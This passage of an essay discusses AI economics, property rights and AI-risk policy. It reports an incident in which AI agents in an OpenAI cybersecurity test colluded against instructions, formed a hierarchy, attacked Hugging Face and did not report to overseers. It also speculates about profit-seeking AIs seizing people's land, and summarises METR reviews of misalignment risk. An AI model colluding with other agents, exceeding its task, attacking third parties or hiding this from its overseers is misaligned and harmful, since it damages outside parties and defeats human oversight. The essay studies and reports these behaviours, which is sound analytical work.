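If the AI gives the person five reports for each inspection, both are better off. The AI saves the time it would have needed to write ten reports, and the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

The AI gains from paying people to inspect the machines only because its own time is limited. An AI that could do unlimited work at once would give up nothing by inspecting them itself, so it would have no reason to pay anyone. People who hope for peaceful trade therefore also need the strong claim to be false.

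Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. No employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than the AI would charge for the same work:

highest wage = (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour) × hourly cost of the AI

In the example, the person inspects one machine an hour and the AI inspects 100. If the AI costs $2,000 an hour to run, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If it costs $2 an hour, the most the person can earn is 2 cents an hour. Wages could therefore fall quickly as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of today's AI work falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a limit of $20 an hour would become $1.25 after two years.

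Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. They could pull as much as before, but tractors and cars had made their work worth less than the cost of keeping them. People have advantages that horses lacked. Some customers prefer human workers, and people can vote, own shares in AI companies and tax the profits.

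Those advantages depend on laws that protect people's rights. Ricardo's argument compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that neither side can take what the other has. Suppose an AI gains $1,000 a year by trading with a farmer but would gain $10,000 a year by covering his land with solar panels. It could offer to buy the land, but if the farmer refused, an AI that cared only about profit would seize it whenever that cost less than the extra $9,000 a year.

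Powerful countries and companies often trade peacefully even when they could use force, since fighting is expensive and destroys things they want. AIs might also need courts to settle disputes among themselves. These are fair reasons to hope that property rights would survive. But AIs could set up rules that protect only one another's property, so people would still need some way to deter AIs from stealing from them.

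### The Hugging Face incident

Limited AI systems have already caused harm by working together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a very difficult cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

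The agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

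Scarcity affected how the agents behaved. The one that started the message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to another agent that had more. Some agents that were unlikely to pass the test took risks to help the group. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This resembles the calculation above, in which an agent with little chance of success has little to lose. Axios also quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but carried on because the task seemed impossible and others were doing the same.

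The incident partly supports Heylighen. The agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and some were willing to end their own runs, so they don't seem to have had a strong drive to survive. They still caused harm, though, and only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

The outside investigators spent six days on the incident and examined only a narrow part of it. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, and it sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The incident shows that an AI can take part in a serious attack without being superintelligent, or even very capable on its own, but not that the agents could have resisted a serious effort to shut them down.

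### METR's review of Anthropic's models

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intended, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

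Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it acknowledges that they may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and that their abilities and behaviour could change suddenly as they get larger.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Their verdict is good evidence that limits were protecting people from these models, but it gives no assurance about later ones.

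It is also getting harder to tell how long that protection will last. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions or focused on the wrong measures of success.

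In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after it had seen far more of the company's data, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If a model is safe only because it can't do something, developers need tests that show when a new model can do it.

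### Policies that rely on limits

Restricting access to chips can slow AI only if AI needs chips, so it would be pointless if no resource were scarce for AI, as the strong claim implies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that claim, and they propose that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

Better algorithms would weaken this kind of limit over time. Suppose a dangerous AI needs more computing power than the law allows, but algorithms become more efficient each year. The limit stops working after

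log(shortage) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

years, where the shortage is the number of times more computing power the AI needs at the start. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly gain that include threefold, over a long period, and sixfold for modern models.

| Computing power needed, compared with the legal limit | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
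|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop people from publishing research that makes AI more efficient. A government could lower the limit each year, but the limit would eventually affect ordinary computers. Restrictions might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computing power for experiments. In that case, the restrictions would last longer than the table suggests.

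Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving cybersecurity and planning for failures. They worry that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and fail badly if the technology spread anyway. Their approach also relies on limits, because defenders need time to prepare.

Slowing development is meant to provide that time. According to Axios, OpenAI has slowed its most advanced development while it improves its safeguards. Platformer, a technology newsletter, discusses whether the Hugging Face findings should lead lawmakers to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. A slowdown would delay medical and other benefits, and it would help little if companies didn't use the time to make AI safer.

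Companies also have reasons to keep expanding while they call for restraint. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for $500 billion in computing deals and for using large amounts of computing power to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before the call to pace development. That may be true, but the deals will still give the company more computing power, which many proposed restrictions would control.

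### Forecasts that expected too little

Experts have often expected AI achievements to come later than they did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

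Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Benjamin Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

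Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI could do longer tasks. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the results. For FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their biggest miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than they expected. This kind of error matters more for safety, because a government that underestimates AI's ability to attack computers may prepare its defences too late.

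Past underestimates of AI are a good reason not to base a safety plan on AI soon reaching a limit, although progress could still slow down. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The lack of large effects fits the view that physical work and institutions slow the effects of AI more than they slow AI itself, but it could also mean that the effects are only just beginning.
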